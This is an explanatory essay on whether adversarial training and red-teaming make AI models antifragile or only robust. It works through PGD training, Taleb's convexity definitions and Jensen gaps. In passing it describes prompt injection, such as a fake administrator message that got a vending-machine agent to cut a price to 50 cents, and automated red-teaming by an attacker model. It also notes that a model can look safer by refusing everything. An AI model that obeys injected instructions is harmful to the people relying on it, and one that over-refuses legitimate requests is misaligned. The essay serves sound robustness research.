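# Does Adversarial Training Make AI Models Antifragile or Only Robust?

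## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and red-teaming

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers generate attacks against a model and then train it to respond correctly to them. For language models, many of the attacks come from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Both practices expose a model to harm in order to strengthen it, so it may seem antifragile, a word the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb coined for things that gain from shocks. The word fits if training on attacks makes the model better than it would have been without them. If the model is only less harmed by attacks, it is robust.

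Robustness and antifragility are easy to confuse. A shop that fits a stronger door after a burglary loses less to the next burglar, but it has not profited from being burgled. If the door also slows down customers, the shop may be worse off on every day without a burglary.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it output a wrong label of their choosing. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs shown in the paper "ostrich", although to a person they looked the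 same as the originals.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. So the stressor here is a directed search for a weak spot, and a model can withstand a lot of ordinary noise but still fail against that search.

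*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the way they add up in a weighted sum. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can increase the sum by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 to each input, each change adds only 0.001 to the sum on average, but together they add 100.

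Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces early cases to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering, in the same year as Szegedy's group, how to find adversarial examples by following gradients.

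Attackers target language models with text. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent that chatted with customers, set prices and ordered stock. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a message made to look as if it came from a trusted administrator got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This was a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. The text can also be in an email or a web page that the model reads while doing another task. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user words a forbidden request so that the model complies.

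### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that most later work on images uses:

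$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for a given input and the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

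For images, $S$ is usually a box around the original in which no pixel may change by more than ε. If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no attack inside the box can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The formula doesn't cover anything outside the box.

This objective also guarantees little about performance on ordinary images. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted changes, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the original image. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore limits the ordinary loss but doesn't necessarily make it as low as possible. A network could do very well on this objective and still perform worse on ordinary images than a network trained without attacks. The mathematics doesn't rule out an improvement either, so experiments are needed to find out which happens.

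### One training step

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pixel values ranged from 0 to 255 and ε was 8.

1. Take a batch of photographs with their correct labels, and shift each one to a random starting point inside its box.
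2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would hurt the model more.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the harmful direction. If that carries it outside the box, put it back on the edge. A pixel value that began at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, so a step from 107 to 109 becomes a step to 108.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the search has taken seven steps.
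5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered photographs and the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

In symbols, with step size α and with $\Pi$ for the operation that returns a point to the box, the search is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Each weight update changes the model slightly, so the search for adversarial examples starts over with the next batch. With seven search steps and one weight update per batch, the method needs about eight passes through the network where ordinary training needs one.

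Training on the attacked image does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, since the attacker will respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks of this type are not smooth everywhere and the search finds the worst point only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also checked the search by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that gradient steps were not missing a much worse point, though this could not rule one out.

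In an early version of adversarial training, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones, but each example required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and weighted the losses on the clean and attacked images equally. Both groups hoped for fewer mistakes on ordinary images, which would count as antifragility rather than only robustness. Mądry and colleagues dropped the separate loss term for clean images and aimed for resistance to attacks.

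### The red-teaming loop

Language-model developers run a looser version of the same cycle. They search for inputs that make the model misbehave, label the results, retrain the model on them or add a filter, and search again.

The search for attacks used to be done mainly by people, who are slow and expensive. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI automated it by training a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. In each round, the program picks a task for the model under attack (the defender), a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The defender then runs with the attack in place.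 GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded if it resists and still finishes its original task. Both models are updated through training. Once GPT-Red was strong enough, OpenAI used its attacks in training the production model GPT-5.6.

Adversarial examples are harder to label in text than in images, and a wrong label trains the model towards the wrong behaviour. An imperceptibly altered photograph keeps its original label, but a person or an automated system has to decide whether a text response was a failure. A program can check whether a model revealed a secret number. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score the response against a rubric of how harmful it is. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains separate attacker, defender and evaluator models, uses a majority vote among several experts to label the evaluator's training data.

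Retraining changes a model's weights. A filter is a separate program that screens inputs or outputs without changing the weights, so any improvement it brings can be credited to the whole system but not to the model itself.

The cycle of finding and fixing jailbreaks continues after release. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests. It also commits to reproducing and mitigating reported jailbreaks, then retesting.

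### Why text is different

The min-max objective needs a set $S$, but researchers haven't agreed on one for text. In *Position*, which argues that research on attacking and defending language models has become harder to do well, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference between images and text to what counts as a failure. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too. An attacker working with images must therefore stay close to the original, and a limit on pixel changes is a reasonable proxy for closeness. With text, instructions for building a weapon are a bad output whatever the input was, so an attacker may role-play, write at enormous length, spread a request over many turns or append gibberish. No natural measure of distance separates the permitted attempts from the rest.

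Text is also discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so gradient search works much less well on text. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people found stronger attacks than automated methods did. That is now out of date, at least for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the same project, reports successful attacks in 84% of a set of test scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers attacking the same model. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

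Developers can restore some limits by hand. GPT-Red may edit only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, sometimes with a cap on length. These rules restrict where the attacker writes far more than what it writes. Red-teaming therefore trains a model on the attacks that were found, without showing that they were close to the worst ones available. It offers no equivalent of the guarantee that a small worst-case loss provides in the image setting.

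### The basic measures

The two main measures of a classifier are clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs attacked at a stated strength. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% at ε = 8. The 45.8% came from a 20-step search, while a 7-step search within the same ε gave 50.0% for the same network. A robust accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and a better attack can always lower it.

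ε appears twice in such experiments. During training it sets the attack dose, meaning how strong the attacks are that the model learns from. At test time it sets the attack strength, meaning how much the attacker may do. For language models, where ε has no obvious equivalent, attack strength usually means the number of attempts or the amount of computing the attacker may spend.

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targeted behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds. Wallace and colleagues use both in different experiments. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$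 and $K = 392$, that is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one.

Errors by the judge that scores attacks can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparing one model before and after retraining can mislead in the same way if retraining changes the style of its answers and the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the new style.

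A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, and OpenAI warns that a model can look safer simply by doing less. Evaluations of language models therefore need a counterpart to clean accuracy, such as performance on ordinary tasks together with the rate at which the models refuse legitimate requests.

### Fragile, robust, resilient, antifragile

Shocks harm a fragile system, and harm it more as they become larger or more variable. A robust system performs about the same under shocks. A resilient system suffers a setback, then returns to its former state. An antifragile system ends up better off because of the shocks.

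The distinction between robust and resilient follows *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which argues that AI safety should aim for antifragility. Taleb distinguishes the two less sharply in the passage the paper quotes: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better."

"Gets better" is too loose a definition of antifragility for a trained model. Almost any successful patch would meet it, since the patch improves the model's performance on the attack that used to break it. Taleb's mathematical definition is stricter, because it concerns the shape of the response as stress rises and falls.

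## How Taleb defines antifragility

Taleb's 2012 book, *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder*, defines the word informally. Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications* quotes the passage: "Some things benefit from shocks; they thrive and grow when exposed to volatility". The classic example is the Hydra of Greek myth, which grows two heads whenever someone cuts one off. *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* (Aven, 2015) retells another of Taleb's examples, in which the opposite of a parcel of glasses marked "fragile" would be a parcel marked "please mishandle".

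Taleb formally defines fragility and antifragility in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea* (2013), a letter replying to *Creative Resilience* (2012), Shermer's review of the book in *Nature*. A thing is fragile if each further unit of a harmful stressor hurts it more than the one before. Its response is concave, meaning that a plot of its payoff against stress bends downward. An antifragile thing has a convex response, which bends upward, and random events bring it more benefit than harm.

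### Jensen's inequality

An option contract shows why the bend matters. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, oil costs \$10 today, and for \$1 you can buy the right to purchase it at \$10 next year. If the price is still \$10 then, the option is worthless and you have lost \$1. If the price is equally likely to be \$8 or \$12, you break even on average. At \$8 you let the option lapse and lose \$1, and at \$12 you make \$2 on the oil, or \$1 after paying for the option. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by \$100 (the example allows negative prices), you make \$99 or lose \$1, for an average gain of \$49.

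The average oil price is \$10 in all three cases, but the buyer does better as the spread widens. This is because the loss stops at \$1 while the gain keeps growing.

Jensen's inequality, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, is the general rule. For a convex payoff $f$ and a random quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The left side is the average payoff when $X$ varies, and the right side is the payoff when $X$ stays at its average. The inequality holds because a straight line joining two points on a convex curve lies above the curve between them. The height of the line's midpoint is the average of the two payoffs, and the curve directly below it shows the payoff at the average of the two $X$ values. A concave curve lies above the line, so the inequality reverses. If the payoff is a straight line, variation doesn't change the average payoff.

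### The Jensen gap

Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, turn the inequality into a measurement that needs only three points:

$$F(x,\lambda) = \frac{f(x+\lambda)+f(x-\lambda)}{2} - f(x)$$

This Jensen gap is the average payoff at two stress levels, $\lambda$ above and $\lambda$ below a midpoint $x$, minus the payoff at the midpoint. For the oil option, the gap is \$1 when the price moves by \$2 and \$50 when it moves by \$100.

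Taleb and West use cancer treatment as an example. A doctor can give the same dose twice, or 120% of it followed by 80%. The total is the same, so any difference in the result comes from the uneven dosing. They also cite research finding that constant high pressure from a mechanical ventilator harms patients, while occasional spikes can help reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs.

Their paper is not consistent about the sign of the gap. In the tumour equations, $f$ is the size of the tumour, so a negative gap is good for the patient, and a few equations later the gap itself changes sign. The simplest convention is to let $f$ always be a benefit, so that unevenness helps when the gap is positive and hurts when it is negative.

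For small $\lambda$ the gap measures the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes. A Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x\pm\lambda) \approx f(x) \pm \lambda f'(x) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}f''(x)$$

When you average the two versions, the slope terms cancel, and subtracting $f(x)$ leaves

$$F(x,\lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2}f''(x)$$

So the gap is positive where the curve bends upward, and doubling a small $\lambda$ roughly quadruples the gap. For large $\lambda$ the approximation is poor, and the three measured payoffs are more reliable. Because the slope cancels, the gap doesn't show whether more stress makes the payoff better or worse, which matters for models under attack.

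### Fragility in the left tail

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, begin with the worst outcomes because an average can hide ruinous ones. Their standard example is a coffee cup, which survives thousands of small knocks and then breaks in one fall. They argue that anything still in existence must be harmed disproportionately more by large shocks than by small ones. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional fraction of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, a person would die within hours from touching objects and pacing around the living room. Likewise, the Earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and buildings could not stand if each one did damage in proportion to its size.

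To make this exact, let $X$ be an outcome for which higher is better, with density $p$ and centre $\Omega$. Choose a threshold $K$ below the centre, such as the point at which the cup breaks. The shortfall below $K$ is

$$\xi(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{K} (\Omega - x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

which adds up how far below the centre the outcomes worse than $K$ lie, weighted by their probability. The same integral taken all the way up to $\Omega$ gives $s^-$, a measure of the spread on the bad side. Fragility is the rate at which the shortfall grows as that spread grows:

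$$V = \frac{\partial \xi}{\partial s^-}$$

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and $K$ lies two standard deviations below the centre. If the spread grows by 10% and $K$ stays where it is, the shortfall grows by about 56%. Modestly misjudging the spread can therefore lead to a large error in estimating extreme losses.

Usually nobody knows the distribution of the outcomes, particularly the rare ones. But it is often possible to see how a thing responds to a source of stress, and Taleb and Douady's first theorem connects the two. Let the outcome be $Y = f(X)$, where $X$ is now the source of stress and $f$ is smooth, rises with $X$ below the centre and leaves the centre in place. Then $Y$ is more fragile than $X$, at matching thresholds, exactly when

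$$\int_{-\infty}^{\Omega} H(x)\,f''(x)\,dx < 0$$

The function $H$ is a weight that depends on the distribution and on $K$. If $K$ is far enough below the centre (more than about 1.6 standard deviations for a normal distribution), $H$ is positive throughout the left tail and turns negative only closer to the centre. Their second theorem follows from this. It says that a payoff that is concave in the tail and linear from there to the centre is more fragile than the source of stress itself.

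In these formulas, bad conditions lie to the left, but with a quantity such as attack strength, conditions get worse to the right. Reversing the axis swaps the tails but doesn't change which way the curve bends, so concavity on the harmful side still indicates fragility.

### Robust and antifragile payoffs

Taleb and Douady define robustness as a cap on fragility. An outcome is $b$-robust beyond $K$ if $V$ is at most $b$ at $K$ and at every lower threshold. A fixed bet qualifies because the gambler cannot lose more than the stake. An insured house also qualifies, as long as the insurer can pay, because the owner loses at most the deductible. The theory does not set the value of $b$, which depends on how much loss someone will tolerate.

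Antifragility needs two measurements, one for each side of the distribution. Under their Definition 2b, a payoff is locally antifragile over a range $[L,H]$ on the good side if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Bounded losses.** The payoff is $b$-robust below the centre.
- **Gains from spread.** $W_X(Y) \ge a\,W(X)$, where $W$ is the counterpart of $V$ for the good side and measures how much the outcomes in the range gain as the upward spread grows. The factor $a$ puts the payoff and its source on the same scale.

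Trial and error is one example of bounded losses, if each failure does little harm and the possible gain from a success has no limit. Taleb (2012) argues in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* that this asymmetry drives scientific discovery more than luck or planning does. The condition on gains is weak if read literally, because a linear payoff only just meets it. A serious claim of antifragility should show a gain strictly larger than a linear payoff would give.

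Taleb and Douady then sort all payoffs into four types, according to the curve and how fat the two tails are. A tail is fat when extreme outcomes are fairly likely.

- **Fragile, concave throughout.** The loss tail is fat and the gain tail is thin. Someone who sells options is in this position, collecting small premiums and occasionally losing a fortune.
- **Fragile, concave for losses and convex for gains.** Both tails are fat. The large gains don't make the position safe, because a large loss may come first and end the game.
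- **Robust, convex for losses and concave for gains.** Both tails are thin. The curve is S-shaped, with a floor and a ceiling.
- **Antifragile, convex throughout.** The loss tail is thin and the gain tail is fat, as for the buyer of the oil option.

Taleb and Douady class an S-shaped payoff as robust because it can neither lose nor gain without limit. This matters for measures of performance such as accuracy, which can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Many other measures also have a floor and a ceiling. Taleb and West nevertheless call the lower, upward-bending part of an S-curve "antifragile". The two papers agree only if "antifragile" describes part of the curve and "robust" describes the whole.

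### A test without a probability distribution

A budget forecast shows how to use the gap. In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects unemployment to average 9% over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion in its own currency. Unemployment has in fact fluctuated by about one percentage point. Running the government's model at the neighbouring values gives these balances:

| Unemployment | Budget balance (billions) |
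|---|---:|
| 8% | −75 |
| 9% | −200 |
| 10% | −550 |

A one-point fall in unemployment from 9% improves the balance by 125 billion, and a one-point rise worsens it by 350 billion. The balances at 8% and 10% average −312.5 billion, so the Jensen gap is −312.5 − (−200) = −112.5 billion. If 8% and 10% were equally likely, the government would underestimate its expected deficit by 112.5 billion, even though its forecast of average unemployment was correct.

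The same numbers look convex if you write the deficit as a positive quantity, since the average of 75 and 550 is 112.5 above the middle value of 200. A caption in Taleb and Douady calls the deficit a convex function of unemployment, while Taleb's technical appendix *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up* calls it concave, using the same example. Times Higher Education's review of *Antifragile* found this vocabulary so confusing that it advised readers to substitute "favourable" and "unfavourable" curvature.

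The calculation did not need the probability of 10% unemployment. Jensen's inequality holds for every distribution, so if the curve is concave over the whole range, any variation within that range lowers the average. The probabilities affect only the size of the loss. If unemployment stayed at 9% four times out of five and was otherwise equally likely to be 8% or 10%, the expected loss from variation would be 22.5 billion. Taleb and Douady compare the test to a faulty ruler that gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing.

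They recommend the same procedure for banks. If a bank passes a stress test for a 15% fall in the stock market, the regulator should also test falls of 10% and 20%. If the bank would lose much more at 20% than at 15%, but only a little less at 10%, its losses are accelerating, and a larger fall would probably cause even worse ones. The bank Dexia got into financial distress shortly after passing a conventional stress test.

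If the curve bends upward in one part of the range and downward in another, the effect of variation depends on how often each part comes up, so the probabilities matter again. Taleb and Douady therefore suggest repeating the calculation with wider and wider steps. Taleb and West also write that the analysis can't apply unless someone can express the response as a number.

### One range and one stressor

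A single curve can pass the test in one place and fail it in another. Taleb and West illustrate this with the Hill function, a standard formula for the response to a drug. In their example the response climbs from 0 to 100 and reaches 50 at a dose of 10:

$$h(x) = \frac{100}{1+(10/x)^{10}}$$

If the response is a benefit, variation helps at low doses and harms at high ones. A steady dose of 8 gives a benefit of 9.7, while alternating between 6 and 10 gives an average of 25.3, a gain of 15.6. A steady dose of 12 gives 86.1, while alternating between 10 and 14 gives an average of 73.3, a loss of 12.8. The curve switches from bending upward to bending downward at a dose of about 9.8. A researcher who tested only low or only high doses would see just one of these effects.

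Local convexity is also common. Taleb and West point out that any smooth response that rises from a floor must bend upward at first, and must bend downward as it nears a ceiling. A positive gap somewhere on a bounded curve is therefore weak evidence that the system is special. In a mixture, such as a tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, the curvature can change sign several times.

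*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) defines antifragility only for a stated range of shock sizes and a stated class of shocks. The limit on size is needed because a large enough shock exhausts any finite buffer, so no physical system is convex for shocks of every size. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), on the security of critical infrastructure, adds that the same configuration may be antifragile to one family of disturbances and fragile to another.

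### Criticism of the concept

Some critics reject the idea altogether because of this dependence on the stressor. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, argue that supposedly antifragile systems are designed to profit from particular stressors and remain vulnerable to others, and that many are less productive than their fragile or resilient counterparts. They conclude that antifragility "does not exist per se" and prefer the older idea of adaptive systems, which evolve together with their stressors. Taleb and West's definition already answers this objection by limiting antifragility to one variable and one range of variation. This preserves the mathematics but gives up the simple division of the world into fragile and antifragile things that made the book popular.

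The finance writer Eric Falkenstein makes a different complaint in Falkenblog's *Antifragility is just Hormesis (to the extent it works)* (2019). The memorable examples, such as bones that strengthen under load or immune systems that need exposure to germs, are cases of hormesis, in which a small dose of something harmful strengthens an organism. Hormesis is about the amount of stress, whereas convexity is about how much the stress varies around a given average. The two can conflict. Suppose that health scores 10 with no exercise, 14 with a moderate amount and 6 with an extreme amount. Some exercise is better than none, but the two extremes average 8, so the gap around the moderate amount is 8 − 14 = −6, and swinging between extremes is worse than keeping steady.

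According to Falkenstein, Taleb replied that hormesis is only a metaphor for antifragility. Taleb and West go further and suggest that organisms may be adapted to a certain pattern of variation, such as occasional fasting, which would show up as a convex response to food over some range. This is testable, but each case needs its own evidence. Aven defends the concept on other grounds, as a reminder to risk analysts that some variation and error now may be necessary for high performance later. That point concerns improvement over time, which a system can achieve without a convex payoff.

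A convex position can still lose money on average. Options gain from volatility, but according to Falkenblog they have poor average returns because buyers pay too much for the chance of a large win. In the oil example, if the price is equally likely to be \$9 or \$11, the option buyer loses \$1 or breaks even, for an average loss of 50 cents. The gap is still +50 cents, because the buyer would have lost \$1 if the price had stayed steady. Astral Codex Ten argues that Taleb's practical advice works only if people systematically underprice antifragility, and doubts that the book establishes this.

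Taleb answers the objection about price in two ways. First, he argues that the best options are not financial. They arise free in nature and technical innovation, and the philosopher Thales got one cheaply when he secured the use of presses before a bumper harvest. Falkenstein replies that in a working market the owner of the presses would charge for that possibility. Second, Taleb (2013), responding to the investment researcher Antti Ilmanen, objects that Ilmanen's figures left out the stock market crash of 1987. In an extreme illustration, an option that pays off only after a move of 20 standard deviations would return 230,000 times its daily cost when the move came, so it would take more than 2,000 years without such a crash to show that selling the option was safe. This is a good reason to distrust short samples, but the Jensen gap still leaves out what someone paid for the convexity,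 so that cost has to be counted separately.

In an earlier Falkenblog post, *Taleb mishandles fragility* (2012), Falkenstein objects that the threshold $K$ is subjective and that curvature alone does not make anything good or bad. Being kind to strangers, for example, is mildly concave because it occasionally goes very wrong, but it is still a sensible habit. Taleb and Douady concede that fragility depends on $K$, since one exposure can be more fragile than another at one threshold and less fragile at a lower one. Anyone applying the test should therefore fix the threshold and the tolerable loss before seeing the results, or it will be too easy to choose values that give the desired verdict.

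Another dispute is about what gains from shocks. Evolution is one of Taleb's main examples, but a harsh winter doesn't strengthen the animals that die in it. Falkenstein argues that the survivors are merely robust and that only the population looks convex. Taleb accepts that the surviving group is stronger than the original one even though its members haven't improved. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically that a group can gain from shocks. It models an economy as a portfolio of firms with limited liability. Each firm's payoff has a floor, which puts an upward kink in its payoff curve. A sum of such curves is convex, so by Jensen's inequality shocks raise the total payoff on average, even as individual firms fail. Whether a system is antifragile can therefore depend on whether one considers the whole group or its individual members.

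Options, evolution and exercise may have little in common beyond being called antifragile, as Astral Codex Ten suggests. Taleb insists in his letter to *Nature* that the link between convexity and gains from disorder is mathematical and does not depend on empirical data. He is right about the link, but only measurement can show whether a particular muscle, market or model has a convex response. There has been little such measurement, at least in people. *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity* (Holton, Wright and colleagues, 2026) searched across disciplines for research on antifragility in human systems and based its review on 18 studies, with the gaps most evident in psychology.

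## How to apply the definition to a model under attack

To test whether attacks have made a model antifragile, a researcher has to choose an exposure to vary, the range to vary it over, a payoff to measure, a model to compare with, and the unit that is supposed to gain. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The exposure

A researcher can vary the strength of the attacks on a finished model, the dose of attacks in its training, or the number of rounds of attack and repair.

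The researcher freezes the model's weights and attacks it with increasing strength. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the permitted size of the change to the input, and separately against the number of search steps or queries. Neither curve should rise. An attacker allowed to make large changes can still make small ones, so a bigger allowance can't leave the attacker worse off. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a rise in accuracy as a sign that the attack is faulty. A finished model therefore can't improve under stronger attack, and at best its accuracy falls more and more slowly.

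To vary the attack dose, the researcher trains several copies of a model on attacks of different strengths and gives them all the same test. In this setup, the payoff can rise with the dose. The setup is also closer to Taleb's examples from the human body. Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, argues that lifting 100 pounds once does a weightlifter more good than lifting 50 pounds twice. The benefit is greater strength later, rather than a better performance during the lift itself.

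The weightlifter's two lifts act on one body, but the points on a dose curve can come from different models. Suppose one copy trains at ε = 4, another at ε = 8 and a third at ε = 12. The Jensen gap around ε = 8 then describes three separately trained models, and doesn't show how a single model would do if its training alternated between 4 and 12. Testing whether uneven training helps requires training that model and comparing it with the one trained steadily at 8.

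Rounds of attack are the loosest kind of exposure. Jin and Lee cite industry red-teaming and Adversarial NLI, a language-understanding benchmark built from adversarial examples collected in successive rounds. They class such work as iterative patching, short of full antifragility. A payoff that rises from round to round shows that the developers are learning from attacks, but the payoff is convex in the number of rounds only if each round adds more than the one before.

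The attacks often change between rounds too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to defend language models of different sizes. The attack used in training grows from 8 search iterations to 64 over the rounds, with 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. This schedule keeps the computing similar across sizes, but a plot of performance against round number would mix the effect of more rounds with that of stronger attacks.

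### The payoff

Accuracy is the usual payoff, but it cannot exceed 100%. A model with a clean accuracy of 95% can gain at most five percentage points from training on attacks, and its accuracy curve has to flatten as it nears 100%. Negative loss cannot rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. The accuracy and negative-loss curves can bend in opposite directions for the same model and the same attacks.

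Here is an invented example. A model's score for the correct answer (the logarithm of its odds) is 4 when nobody attacks, and it falls by 1 for each unit of attack strength. A straight-line fall is plausible for small changes, because they add up in a weighted sum. The results at three strengths are:

| Attack strength | Probability of the correct answer | Negative loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 50.0% | −0.69 |
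| 6 | 11.9% | −2.13 |
| 8 | 1.8% | −4.02 |

The Jensen gap around strength 6 is +14.0 percentage points for the probability and −0.23 for the negative loss. The probability is already near its minimum, so further attack can barely lower it, while the loss keeps growing because the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy or probability is the better payoff if all wrong answers do equal harm. The negative loss is better if confident mistakes do more harm, and by that measure the model is fragile.

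Taleb and West complain of a similar problem in cancer research. Researchers commonly convert tumour measurements into the fraction of cells that survive, which hides convexity in the underlying growth rate.

Some payoffs leave more room for gains. Carlini and colleagues mention one, the average size of the smallest change that fools a model, which can keep rising after accuracy at a fixed ε has levelled off. For a language model, the payoff could be the difficulty of the tasks it completes. Training on attacks could in principle keep raising that difficulty, whereas an attack success rate can't fall below zero.

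Taleb's definition also requires bounded losses. Accuracy always meets this requirement because it can't fall below 0%, but a model that gets everything wrong is useless, so the bound should be a level of performance that users can tolerate. Accuracy also counts every failure equally, whether an agent gives away a snack or leaks a customer's records, so a bound on accuracy doesn't limit the damage from a single failure.

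A positive gap can also come from a quantity that doesn't measure performance. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) tested five ways of organising language-model agents on 500 prompts about banking risk, with added contradictions, overload, ambiguity and stale information. Answer quality, as scored by an automated judge, fell by about a third for all five systems, yet each had a positive "distributional Jensen gap".

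The researchers estimated from the answers how much stress each system appeared to be under, and compared the variance of those estimates with the variance of the stress they had designed. Their gap is the difference between the two, and it is positive when the apparent stress varies more than the designed stress. They say that a positive gap does not imply better performance, but offer it as a sign that a system might have something to learn from the stress. Finding out whether a system could learn from it would require a test of improved performance.

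### The range

Another invented example shows how much the verdict depends on the range. A classifier has these accuracies:

| Attack strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 5% |

The accuracies on either side of strength 2 average 65%, which is 15 points below the 80% at strength 2. Those on either side of strength 6 average 22.5%, which is 12.5 points above the 10% at strength 6. The gap changes from negative to positive even though every increase in strength lowers accuracy.

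The reason is easiest to see by counting images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal accuracy curve as the share of inputs for which the smallest successful change is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \Pr(\delta^\star > \varepsilon)$$

where $\delta^\star$ is the size of that smallest change. Out of every 100 images in the example, 10 break between strengths 0 and 2, then 40, then 30, then 5. The gap around any strength is half the difference between the number that broke just before it and the number that break just after it. Around strength 6, that is half of 30 − 5. The gap is positive because the attacker has almost run out of images to break.

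If the breaking points have a smooth density $p$, then $\rho''(\varepsilon) = -p'(\varepsilon)$, so the curve is convex wherever breaking points become rarer as $\varepsilon$ increases. Because the number of images is limited, breaking points must eventually become rarer, so even a very weak classifier's curve is convex over some range of high attack strengths.

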